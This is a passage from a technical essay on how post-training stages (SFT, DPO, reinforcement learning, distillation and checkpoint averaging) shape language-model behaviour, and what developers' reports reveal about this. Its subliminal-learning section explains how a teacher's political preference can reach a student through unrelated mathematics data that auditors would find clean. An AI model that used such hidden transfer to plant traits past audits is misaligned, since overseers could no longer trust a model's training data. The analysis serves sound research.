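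The first proof assumes that SFT has worked perfectly, so that the model's probabilities $p_{\text{SFT}}$ equal the frequencies in the SFT data. It also assumes that reinforcement learning then reaches the ideal result for a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the SFT model. This is the reweighting formula that Li and Liu use to define elicitation, with the SFT model in place of the base model. Substituting it into the SFT loss gives

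$$L_{\text{SFT}}(p_{\text{RL}}) - L_{\text{SFT}}(p_{\text{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_y\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\, r(x,y)\right] \ge 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and the answers $y$ come from the SFT data. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average.

The result follows from the first assumption alone. A model that matches the data perfectly already has the lowest possible loss on them, so any training that changes its probabilities on those prompts must raise the loss. Suppose the SFT data contain two answers equally often, and reinforcement learning moves the model from 50 percent on each to 90 percent on the first. The SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, but if the second answer was wrong, the model has improved.

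If SFT has not fit its data perfectly, later reinforcement learning can lower the SFT loss. Suppose the data contain only the first answer, but SFT stopped early, when the model gave that answer a probability of 50 percent. Reinforcement learning that raises this to 90 percent lowers the SFT loss from 0.69 to 0.11. Real SFT stages do not fit their data perfectly, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly.

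The second proof assumes that SFT moves the model some minimum distance $a$ from the result of reinforcement learning, measured by the divergence between their probabilities. It also assumes that every move away from that result costs reward in proportion to the distance, at a rate $\lambda > 0$. The average reward $J$ must then fall:

$$J(p_{\text{SFT}}) \le J(p_{\text{RL}}) - \lambda a$$

The second assumption already contains most of this conclusion. Niu and colleagues justify the assumption by treating the reinforcement learning result as a local maximum of the reward. But their training objective also penalizes moving away from the starting model, so its optimum generally does not maximize the reward. SFT on good answers could then raise the reward. Another of their results limits how much a small SFT update can increase the reward, but does not rule out an increase.

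Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3 0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When GRPO followed SFT, loss on the SFT test data rose above the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy fell to about 67 percent, below the base model's 69 percent. They do not report accuracy after SFT alone, so this SFT stage might have lowered accuracy whatever came before it.

A model can also perform better despite a higher SFT loss. In the earlier study of word problems, for instance, adding GRPO after SFT greatly raised the share of solved problems. In general, a later stage with a different objective seems likely to move a model away from the optimum of an earlier one. This explains why stages interact, but not which mechanisms will change or in which direction.

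### The same stages in two Olmo 3 lineages

Think and Instruct, the two main lineages of Olmo 3, both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. Karouzos and colleagues compared how each stage changed the diversity of the 7B models' answers. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set at 100.

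| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In Think, SFT accounts for all the diversity loss that remains at the end of training. In Instruct, DPO accounts for a large share of the loss, and reinforcement learning reduces diversity a little further, whereas in Think it restored some. A researcher who had studied only Think might conclude that DPO barely affects diversity.

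The contrast at SFT is larger than the table suggests. Think-SFT left 38 percent of the base model's diversity, a loss of 62 points. Instruct-SFT, which starts from Think-SFT in the same model family, raised diversity by 24 points to 62 percent, restoring over a third of what had been lost. Instruct's two remaining stages then lowered diversity by 23 and 5 points.

Karouzos and colleagues relate the differences to the training data. Two related reasoning models wrote nearly all the answers for Think-SFT, while the data for Instruct-SFT came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two SFT stages also started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from retraining a model whose answers had already become uniform.

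Think had less diversity left to lose when DPO began, which may explain part of the difference in DPO's effect. It doesn't explain all of it, because DPO removed about 11 percent of Think's remaining diversity and about 37 percent of Instruct's. Some of the rest may come from the preference data, which also differed.

The answer format does not explain the pattern. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers, but diversity did not recover.

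The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the reward. RL-Zero models trained to follow precise instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity on average, and those trained on code kept 88 percent. The effect of a stage also depended on the task. The last stage of Instruct removed 37 points of diversity on school mathematics, but an average of 5 points over all tasks.

Whether post-training makes answers more alike depends on how similarity is measured. On story writing, the Think model's answers became much closer in meaning but more varied in wording. Part of the lost diversity is errors that the model no longer makes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the decline in diversity remained on one code benchmark, but 83 percent remained on a test of instruction following.

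Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, studies narrowing with a different quantity, the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue at each token. Alignment training lowers it sharply near the start of an answer. It also falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models, so a stage that lengthens answers can appear to narrow them more than it does. For OLMo 2, Yang's ratio between base and aligned models uses the DPO checkpoint as the aligned model, so it combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

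### Model size

A result at one model size may not hold at another, even when the models share a name and a list of stages. In the evaluation-awareness study, SFT strengthened the effect of steering in the 7B version of Olmo 3 but weakened it in the 32B version.

Those models differed in their SFT and DPO stages as well as in size. Developers usually adjust data and settings when they train a larger model, so a researcher who applies a result from a small open model to a large undisclosed one assumes that neither the size nor these adjustments affect the result.

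The distillation experiments are a cleaner test of the effect of size, because the researchers gave Qwen3 students of different sizes the same data and the same 14B teacher. The 4B student closed 44.5 percent of the accuracy gap between itself and the teacher, and the smaller students closed less of theirs.

### Which effects replicate across seven lineages

Showing that a stage's effect carries over between recipes requires evidence from different recipes. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven lineages: the base model, an SFT model, and a later model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. Copies of each checkpoint played games against one another in which cooperation benefits the group but usually leaves the player who cooperates worse off. In one game, players decide whether to keep a point or put it into a pool that grows and is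 then shared equally. Each game lasted 200 rounds.

Liu and colleagues varied how much history the players could see, listing the last two rounds in the prompt in some runs and the last forty in others. Averaged over six games in which players choose between two actions, showing more history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the SFT models and 10.9 in the later ones. The researchers call this decline the "memory curse".

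The table shows, in percentage points, how much each stage changed the effect of a longer history on cooperation. A negative number means the stage made cooperation fall further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses rewards based on people's preferences between answers.

| Lineage | From base to SFT | From SFT to the later model | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −16.2 | −1.9 | DPO |
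| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −15.2 | +4.6 | DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B | −7.4 | −6.9 | DPO |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | −6.5 | −4.1 | GRPO |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | −4.9 | −8.8 | RLHF |
| Zephyr 7B | −3.7 | −2.0 | DPO |
| InternLM2 7B | +5.3 | −0.5 | RLHF |

The direction of SFT's effect replicates fairly well, with six of the seven lineages showing a larger decline after it. Among those six, the effect ranges from −3.7 to −16.2 points. The average is −6.9, with a 95 percent interval of about −13.7 to −0.2, which only just excludes zero.

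That interval describes the average of many such lineages. The range for a single new model is wider because lineages differ. It is about −26 to +12 points if the effects are roughly normally distributed and the new recipe is of the same kind as these seven. A stage effect can therefore be real on average but still be a poor guide to one undisclosed model. Even this range may be too narrow, because commercial recipes can differ from the published ones and two of the seven lineages, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, come from the same institute.

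The later stages are less consistent. They made the decline larger in six lineages, but by an average of only 2.8 points, and the interval includes zero. The four that used DPO range from −6.9 to +4.6, so even the same algorithm can have opposite effects.

The change in overall cooperation after SFT varies even more. In the pool game with forty visible rounds, the later models contributed 0.8 points less often than the SFT models on average, with a standard deviation of 20.4 points across lineages. When the models made a single decision with no past or future rounds, the later models contributed 8.6 points more often. A researcher could therefore find that the last stage increases cooperation, reduces it or leaves it unchanged, depending on the lineage and the test.

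Liu and colleagues also followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven checkpoints. When given a longer history, all six checkpoints after the base model lost more cooperation than the base model did. One late stage, reinforcement learning on instruction following, raised the overall level of cooperation with both short and long histories, but the sensitivity to history persisted.

The base models' low sensitivity to history calls for some caution, as it did in the research on caving. In a game where players pay to help others, the base models cooperated on 53 to 54 percent of decisions regardless of the size of the benefit. Models that mostly ignored the payoffs and chose almost at random would do much the same. SFT may have made the models respond more to the prompt in general, including its history. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the base models, InternLM2 and the Qwen3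 model behind Nemotron-Cascade, cooperated noticeably less when they saw more history.

### What carries over to an undisclosed recipe

The findings that replicate best are about the direction of a stage's effect, not its precise size or how much of a change the stage caused. Training on a teacher's answers passed on the teacher's preferences in every group of comparisons, including those between model families. SFT increased sensitivity to past rounds in most lineages. It is also reasonable to expect a recipe with SFT and DPO to make a model's answers more alike in meaning, since both supervised Olmo 3 lineages ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. These two lineages are weaker evidence than two independent recipes would be, because Instruct descends from Think-SFT.

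Claims that one stage is responsible for most of an effect are much less likely to hold for other recipes. The stage responsible differs between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, and it would change again for a developer who used broader SFT data or a milder DPO stage. The same applies to claims that a stage had little effect, because a small change at DPO may mean either that preference training does not influence the mechanism or that SFT had already changed it as far as it would go.

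The effects of reinforcement learning are especially hard to predict from the name alone, because they depend on the starting model, which generates the training text, and on the reward the developer chooses. Reinforcement learning raised diversity in one Olmo 3 lineage and lowered it in the others. Some effects recur across recipes, such as hints influencing the model more, but the evidence for that one comes from only two recipes, both from the Allen Institute.

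A researcher can make a result easier to apply to other recipes by repeating the stage on several starting models and with data from several sources, and reporting the range of effects along with the average. The introspection study did part of this for preference training, but its results do not establish that preference training produced most of the ability in Gemma.

An undisclosed recipe may also include a kind of stage that the open model never went through. Some developers have recently used on-policy distillation to train one student model from several specialised teacher models. Olmo 3 has no such stage, so its checkpoints offer no direct evidence of what that stage does.

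## Are the released base and chat models the two ends of one training path?

The difference between the base and chat models is a sum of stage updates only if the developer took the released base model, trained it through one stage after another and released the result. Many recipes don't work this way. Post-training may have started from a different checkpoint, some stages copy behaviour from other models that have their own training histories, and developers sometimes average checkpoints before continuing training.

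### Abilities that predate post-training

The boundary between pretraining and post-training depends on which checkpoint the developer releases as the base model. That checkpoint has usually gone through mid-training.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from before and after mid-training for one ability, writing instructions for practical tasks. Its benchmark has 7,000 goals collected from web pages, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The tested model writes a list of steps for each goal, and a judge model checks it for any omission or error that would prevent a person from reaching the goal. The score is the percentage of lists with no such failure.

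| Model | End of main pretraining | After mid-training (released base) | After post-training (released chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 |

A researcher who compares only the released 7B base and chat models sees a gain of 5.07 points. But the gain since the end of main pretraining is 16.93 points, and 70 percent of it came from mid-training. In the 1B model, the whole gain came from mid-training, and the score fell slightly afterwards.

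The figures for post-training are also less certain than those for mid-training. Chang and colleagues worded the prompts for base and chat models slightly differently. They also found that longer answers tend to score higher, and the base and chat models' answers differed in length. The 7B chat model's answers averaged 96 tokens and its base model's 90, while the 1B chat model's answers were shorter than its base model's. The 7B model's answers stayed at about 90 tokens throughout mid-training.

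Mid-training could have raised the scores by showing the models the web pages behind the test. To check the size of this effect, Chang and colleagues mid-trained Olmo 3 7B with different numbers of copies of the source pages. Ten copies made the model predict those pages almost perfectly but raised its score on the matching tasks only from 14.0 to 16.5. A single copy gave the highest score, 17.3.

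Pretraining also affects how much a later stage can add. Chang and colleagues applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to Olmo 3 7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. SFT added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the checkpoint from a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the one from the end. Comparing the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would correctly place the 20.3-point gain in that stage, but most of the gain also required the later part of pretraining.

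Some base models, including those of Olmo 3, have already trained on the kind of text that developers use for SFT. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 base models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, including trillions that earlier Qwen2.5 models generated as textbooks, question-answer pairs, instructions and code. A second phase of pretraining, on about five trillion tokens, raised the proportion of reasoning and synthetic data.

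The team does not report what share of the data is instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how much a Qwen3 base model has been trained to answer them. But an experimenter who applies GRPO to one of these models, as Chaudhry did with the counting puzzles, starts from a model already trained on instructions as well as ordinary documents. Some of the behaviour that GRPO brings out may have come from the Qwen2.5 models that generated the instruction text.

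### When the released base model is not the parent

A published base model with the right name may still be the wrong starting point. The developers of InternLM2 released two pretrained 7B models, internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b, and the second had additional pretraining. Liu and colleagues found in the documentation of the SFT model that its parent was the first, and used that one in their study of cooperation. A researcher who chose internlm2-7b because of its simpler name would be comparing two branches. Let $\theta_P$ be the true parent and $\theta_B$ the other base model. Then

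$$\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_B = (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_P) - (\theta_B - \theta_P)$$

The first bracket is the change from post-training. The second is the change from the additional pretraining, which the chat model never had. This second change is subtracted, so everything it added appears to be missing from the chat model. If the additional pretraining taught internlm2-7b a new concept, crosscoder results could make it look as if post-training had removed that concept.

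SmolLM2's documentation lists a parent with a context length of 8,000 tokens, but Liu and colleagues used the published base model. If these are different checkpoints, the reported change between base and SFT may come partly from training that extended the context.

A third example is Limite 1B, a small mathematics model from the company Paradigma. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes two released checkpoints that could both pass for the final model's base. The final model descends from the first, called Base, and not from the second. To make the second, the team trained three copies of Base on about six billion tokens of high-quality pretraining data and selected post-training data, then averaged the results.

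Given a prompt that opens a reasoning trace, Base solved 59.2 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, and the averaged model solved 80.2 percent. The final model started from Base, so it had to acquire that extra ability separately. Using the averaged model as the starting point would make much of the final model's ability appear to predate post-training.

If the developer has not released the chat model's parent, as with Qwen3 32B, the difference between the chat model and any substitute parent includes the same kind of unknown term.

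### Distillation from models with their own histories

Distillation makes a chat model depend on the training history of a second model, its teacher. The largest Qwen3 models went through several stages of SFT and reinforcement learning. The Qwen team trained the smaller ones by distillation from larger models, first off-policy and then on-policy, and reports that this gave better results than reinforcement learning with less compute.

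The difference between a small Qwen3 base model and its chat version can therefore include behaviour that a larger model learned through reinforcement learning. Publishing every checkpoint of the small model would show when it acquired the behaviour, but not which of the larger model's training stages produced it.

DeepSeek uses distillation to combine its own models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models. Each specialist starts from the base model and goes through SFT on data from one field, such as mathematics or coding, then GRPO with rewards for that field. Separate specialists also learn to reason at different lengths.

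A single student then generates answers, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_i), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_v p_\theta(v) \log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_i(v)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probabilities specialist $i$ assigns, $w_i$ is its weight, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens at a given point in the student's answer. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the student and specialist assign the same probabilities.

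Simpler versions of on-policy distillation score only the token the student sampled. Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.51, but the estimate from one token is either −0.59 or 1.61, depending on which token was sampled. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because single-token estimates vary so much that they can make training unstable.

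When several specialists score the same text, the student can learn a preference that none of them has. If the weights sum to one, the probabilities that minimise the loss at a given point are

$$p^*(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i}$$

where $Z$ makes them sum to one. With two specialists of equal weight, this could give:

| Next token | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Ideal student |
|---|---|---|---|
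| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The student ranks C first, though both specialists rank it second. This effect should be limited in practice, because DeepSeek's student learns mainly from the specialist whose field matches the task. It could still matter for a prompt that belongs to two fields, such as a request to write code for a math problem.

### Seven teachers and one student

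Motif 3, from the company Motif Technologies, is a model with 314 billion weights, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. As *Motif 3* (2026) describes it, post-training had these steps:

1. The team trained a trial model with SFT, looked for the tasks it failed at, and created training examples that targeted those failures.
2. They returned to the pretrained checkpoint and trained a general SFT model on a larger collection that included the new examples.
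3. From the general SFT model, they trained six teachers with GRPO, using automatic checks in 13 domains. They trained a seventh teacher, for software engineering, with SFT.
4. They used on-policy distillation to combine the abilities of all seven teachers in a single general student.

The trial model is not an ancestor of Motif 3, since none of its weights were passed on. But it still influenced the final model, because its failures determined some of the step 2 examples used to train the general SFT model.

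Suppose a researcher finds that Motif 3 has a mechanism for checking intermediate results, and that the mathematics teacher has it too but the general SFT model does not. The mechanism first appeared in the student during distillation, but it would probably be missing if the team had not applied GRPO to the teacher. It is therefore correct to attribute the mechanism to distillation, as the stage when the student acquired it, and also to reinforcement learning, which it probably depended on even though the student itself never trained on a task reward.

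Neither GRPO nor distillation could have produced the mechanism without the other. Without GRPO, the teacher would still be identical to the general SFT model. If the student also started from that model, its probabilities would already match the teacher's, so the divergence would be zero and distillation would not change the student.

By the same reasoning, an ability in software engineering traces back to the seventh teacher's SFT data. One distillation stage can thus pass on the results of different methods, so we can't tell which method produced a mechanism just from knowing that it appeared during that stage.

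### Does it matter how the teacher was trained?

In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student is affected by how its teacher was trained, and not only by how well the teacher performs. In each of three fields, they trained one teacher with SFT and another with GRPO, both from Qwen3.5-9B, and selected checkpoints with broadly similar scores. They then distilled each teacher on-policy into a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

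| Field | Starting model | SFT teacher | Its best student | RL teacher | Its best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a phone | 17.66 | 22.79 | 19.94 | 23.36 | 24.22 |
| Geometry | 79.70 | 88.52 | 90.68 | 84.19 | 91.51 |
| Locating items on a screen | 65.19 | 68.24 | 70.36 | 67.71 | 71.22 |

The RL teachers' students did better in every field, even the two where the RL teacher was weaker. When Huang and colleagues distilled all three teachers of each kind into one student, the RL teachers' student again did better, averaging 60.04 percent against 58.97.

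Most of these differences are small. The largest is in operating a phone, with 85 successes against 70 in 351 attempts. Huang and colleagues also chose each student's best checkpoint by its score on the same tests, which tends to exaggerate results.

They propose that reinforcement learning moved the teachers a shorter distance from the shared starting weights, which made them easier to imitate. In all three fields the RL teacher had moved less. The student's 20 most likely tokens also came to match the RL teacher's faster, or matched them better throughout. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the teachers differed in other ways too. In geometry, for example, the SFT teacher learned from worked solutions and the RL teacher only from final answers.

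In five of the six cases the student surpassed its teacher, so it gained more during distillation than the teacher had gained. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the student improved only by copying what the teacher had learned.

How much reinforcement learning contributed depends on what it is compared with. Without GRPO, the teacher for locating items on a screen would have been the starting model itself, and distillation would have left the student at 65.19 percent. Training the teacher with GRPO added 6.03 points to the student's score, which is 0.86 points more than training the teacher with SFT added.

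In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher gets extra information, such as a reference solution in the prompt, and the student learns to imitate its predictions. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined one such method for mathematics, in which the teacher also had its reasoning mode switched on and the student did not. Removing the reference solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. Most of the gain came from teaching the student to behave as the model already did in reasoning mode. The student therefore improved during distillation largely by adopting behaviour that came from earlier training.

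### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the study of value preferences, student models similarly acquired a teacher's opinions from its answers to mathematics problems.

One reason this can happen is that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Let the teacher's special training change the shared weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $a$. For a prompt unrelated to that training, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's output for a small change in its weights, so the teacher's output has shifted by about $Ja$. If the student minimises half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, is

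$$\delta = \eta J^\top J a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a^\top \delta = \eta \|Ja\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that the special training made to the teacher. If that training shifted the unrelated output at all, the student moves some way in the teacher's direction.

A toy model has two weights, both starting at 0. The first sets the strength of a political preference, and the answer to a mathematics problem depends on the sum of the two. Special training raises the teacher's first weight to 1, which also raises its answer to the mathematics problem from 0 to 1. When a student learns to copy this answer, training raises both of its weights equally. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student ends at (0.5, 0.5). Its answer now matches the teacher's exactly, and it has acquired half of the teacher's political preference, although an auditor would find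 no political opinions in its training data.

The argument applies only when the changes are small and the models share a starting point. The three teachers and the student in Train4Merge shared one, as did the teachers of Motif 3. A small Qwen3 model and its larger teacher do not share weights, so the argument gives no reason to expect transfer between them. But shared weights can't be the only route, because in the study of value preferences a Llama teacher's preferences also reached students from the Qwen and OLMo families. The wording of the answers must have carried some information about the teacher's preferences.

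A stage that a developer describes as distillation on mathematics may also have altered the model's opinions or refusals, so the subject of a distillation stage is weak evidence about what the stage could have changed.

### Averages that no training run visited

Merging gives a checkpoint two or more parents. Although an averaged model's weights lie between those of its parents, its behaviour doesn't have to. Suppose one weight, $u$, writes a signal into the residual stream, and a weight in a later layer, $v$, reads it. The resulting behaviour has strength $u \times v$, so it depends on both weights being present.

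| Checkpoint | $u$ | $v$ | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged model has the behaviour, but no checkpoint from either training run shows any sign of it. Both runs and the averaging are necessary, because the behaviour's strength would be 0 if the developer had replaced either run with the base model before averaging, or had not averaged at all.

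Averaging can also destroy a behaviour that both parent models have. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a strength of 1, but their average is (0, 0), which gives a strength of 0.

The averaged base model of Limite 1B is a less extreme example from a real network. With a reasoning trace, the three runs that went into it solved 71.6, 73.0 and 74.6 percent of MATH-500, and the averaged model solved 80.2 percent. That is 28 more of the 500 problems than the best run solved. Averaging improved an ability that the runs already had. On a test of school mathematics without reasoning traces, however, the averaged model scored 17 points below Base, possibly because the example problems in the prompt suited it poorly.

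The final Limite model went through more averaging during post-training:

| Step | Starting weights | Text or scores it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distillation | Base | 5.5 million solutions by VibeThinker-3B, with its token probabilities |
| 2. Average | Last five checkpoints of step 1 | None |
| 3. DPO | Step 2 | Pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B |
| 4. Two runs of reinforcement learning | Step 3 | Its own answers |
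| 5. Short SFT | Step 4 | Solutions by two Qwen3.8 models, its own solutions, and proofs |
| 6. Average | Steps 4 and 5 | None |
| 7. Short SFT | Step 6 | A different mix of the same kinds of material |
| 8. Average | Steps 6 and 7 | None |
| 9. Reinforcement learning with a critic | Step 8 | Its own answers, with the critic's estimates of success |

Prignano and colleagues added the SFT stages because reinforcement learning had stopped improving the model. The model learned new material from SFT but also moved away from the way of answering it had learned through reinforcement learning. As a compromise, they averaged the checkpoints from before and after SFT.

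This kind of average has a simple form. If $\theta_R$ is the checkpoint after reinforcement learning, $s$ is the SFT update, and the later checkpoint has weight $w$ in the average, then

$$(1-w)\,\theta_R + w\,(\theta_R + s) = \theta_R + w s$$

The average keeps the fraction $w$ of the SFT update, or half of it if the two checkpoints are weighted equally. From the weights before SFT and after averaging, a researcher could not tell whether the team had halved a large SFT update or kept a smaller one whole. The averaged model also lies on the straight line between the two checkpoints, whereas training normally follows a curved path between them. Saving the weights after every step of SFT would therefore probably not have produced a copy of the averaged model.

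The averaging in steps 6 and 8 can also obscure a mechanism's history. Suppose that reinforcement learning in step 4 strengthened a mechanism, SFT in step 5 erased it, and averaging in step 6 restored half of it. Someone who compared only steps 4 and 6 would wrongly conclude that SFT had weakened the mechanism by half.

### The recipe as a branching graph

A graph with two kinds of arrows can represent all of these recipes. One kind shows where a checkpoint's weights came from. The other shows which models influenced its training in some other way, by writing text, scoring answers or determining the choice of examples. For checkpoint $j$,

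$$\theta_j = F_j\big(\{\theta_i\}_{i \in W_j},\ \{\text{outputs of } \theta_i\}_{i \in D_j},\ X_j\big)$$

where $W_j$ is the set of models that supplied weights, $D_j$ is the set that supplied outputs, $X_j$ is all other data, and $F_j$ is the training or averaging procedure. In a simple chain, every $W_j$ contains one checkpoint and every $D_j$ is empty. Merging puts several checkpoints in $W_j$, and distillation puts the teachers in $D_j$. The graph for Motif 3, with solid arrows for weights and dotted ones for outputs, looks like this:

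```
pretrained model   --->  trial SFT model
pretrained model   --->  general SFT model  <...  trial SFT model
general SFT model  --->  seven teachers
general SFT model  --->  Motif 3            <...  seven teachers
```

The difference between the base and chat models covers only the training path along the solid arrows, from the pretrained model through the general SFT model to Motif 3. Reinforcement learning is not on that path, although it was used to train six of the seven teachers.

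To attribute a mechanism to a stage of such a recipe, a researcher has to identify the checkpoint that the stage trained, which may be a teacher, and how the change reached the released model. The researcher also has to specify what would have replaced the stage, because replacing a teacher's GRPO training with SFT can have a much smaller effect than leaving the teacher untrained. If checkpoints were averaged along the way, the researcher must also specify whether the developer would still have averaged the remaining ones, and with what averaging weights.

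A teacher and a student can share a mechanism even if the student didn't learn it from the teacher. In Motif 3, both could have inherited it from the general SFT model. To show that the teacher passed it on, a researcher would have to show that the general SFT model lacks the mechanism, and preferably that a student distilled without that teacher lacks it too. Without those checkpoints, an outsider depends on the developer's description even to know which models were used to train which others.

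## What do technical reports disclose, and what can be inferred from it?

A technical report is a developer's own account of how it built a model. It helps attribute a mechanism to a training stage to the extent that it rules out recipes. Let $D$ be everything the developer has disclosed, and let $\mathcal{R}(D)$ be the set of recipes that are consistent with $D$ and produce the released weights. An attribution follows from the disclosure only if it is true of every recipe in that set.

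In the earlier two-weight model, knowing the order of SFT and DPO doesn't show how much each stage changed either weight. If the developer also discloses that refusal was already at its final value of 3 after SFT, we can infer that it reached that level during SFT, but we still don't know which stage produced the flattery. Most technical reports leave many more possible recipes than Olmo 3, whose public data, code and checkpoints rule out nearly all but the actual one.

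### Three recipes as their developers describe them

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers Google DeepMind's open models with 1 to 27 billion weights, and its main account of post-training takes up about a page. The Gemma team used an "improved version" of distillation, and the teacher was a large chat model that the team doesn't name. The team also used RL based on improved versions of three methods, BOND, WARM and WARP. BOND trains a model to match the best of several of its own answers. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which score answers, and WARP averages the weights of models that have gone through RL. The rewards came from human feedback, from running code and from known solutions to mathematics problems. The team does not explain how it improved any of these methods.

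The *Qwen3 Technical Report* is more specific about the two flagship models, which have 32 and 235 billion weights. Their post-training had four stages:

1. **Cold start.** SFT on worked reasoning about mathematics, code, logic and science. An earlier Qwen model, QwQ-32B, wrote the answers.
2. **Reasoning RL.** GRPO on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check.
3. **Thinking Mode Fusion.** More SFT, which teaches the model to answer with or without a reasoning trace, depending on a flag in the prompt.
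4. **General RL.** Training on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences.

In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage describes a recipe of the newer multi-teacher kind for a model with 250 billion weights. Upstage first post-trained the model with SFT and then with RL in many fields. It then trained twelve specialist models and used on-policy distillation to combine them into one student. Three of the specialists cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover preferences and alignment, including one for safety and one for abstaining from answers. Upstage describes its agent tasks at length but says the data composition of the first two stages is "outside the scope" of the report.

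| | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 32B and 235B | Solar Open 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage order | Not stated | Four stages, in order | Four stages, in order |
| Algorithms | Improved BOND, WARM and WARP | GRPO in stage 2, none named for stage 4 | A form of GRPO, and a fully described distillation objective |
| Settings | None for post-training | 170 updates in stage 2 (235B) | Few numerical values |
| Data | Filters and purposes | Sources and filters, few sizes | Agent tasks only |
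| Teachers | One, unnamed | QwQ-32B in stage 1 | Twelve, listed by field |
| Merging | Reward models, and chat models through WARP | None mentioned | In pretraining only |
| Scores by stage | None | After stages 2, 3 and 4 (32B) | None for post-training |
| Checkpoints between base and chat | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

### When a list of stages rules out a method

A list of training stages can rule out a method only if the list is complete, and the one for Gemma 3 is not. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* names distillation and RL in its section on instruction tuning, but a later section on safety adds that the team used "both SFT and RLHF" to steer the models away from undesirable behaviour. The SFT could be a separate stage or another name for part of the distillation. Neither section names DPO, but the first does not name SFT either, so the omission is weak evidence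 that Gemma 3 was trained without DPO.

The Qwen and Solar teams both state that post-training had four stages, which makes an unlisted fifth stage less likely. The names of the stages can still mislead. "Thinking Mode Fusion" is SFT, though the name suggests merging. "Cold start" is also SFT, and it is off-policy distillation too, because QwQ-32B wrote the answers. The Gemma team cites three papers for "distillation" in its report, but only one is about on-policy distillation of language models, so a reader can't tell whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text.

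General descriptions can also fit some parts of a recipe better than others. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes each specialist as going through SFT in its field and then RL with verifiable rewards. This makes sense for mathematics, where a program can check an answer, but less sense for the specialist in human preferences, since no program can verify that people prefer one reply to another. That specialist may have had some other kind of training, possibly including DPO.

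Even a complete list of a student model's training stages leaves out how its teachers were trained. If DPO shaped the answers of QwQ-32B or the unnamed Gemma teacher, it could have influenced the student without appearing in the list.

The details of an algorithm can rule out more explanations than its name can. In the last stage of Solar Open 2, each prompt goes to exactly one specialist teacher, and the student is trained only to match that teacher's probabilities. Two teachers never score the same answer, so this stage can't produce the blended preference in the earlier three-token example. The stage also has no reward for correct answers, because the team considered the teachers' rewards already implicit in their probabilities. If a mechanism first appeared in the student during this stage, RL could have contributed to it only through the teachers or through the student's earlier training.

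### How much silence is worth

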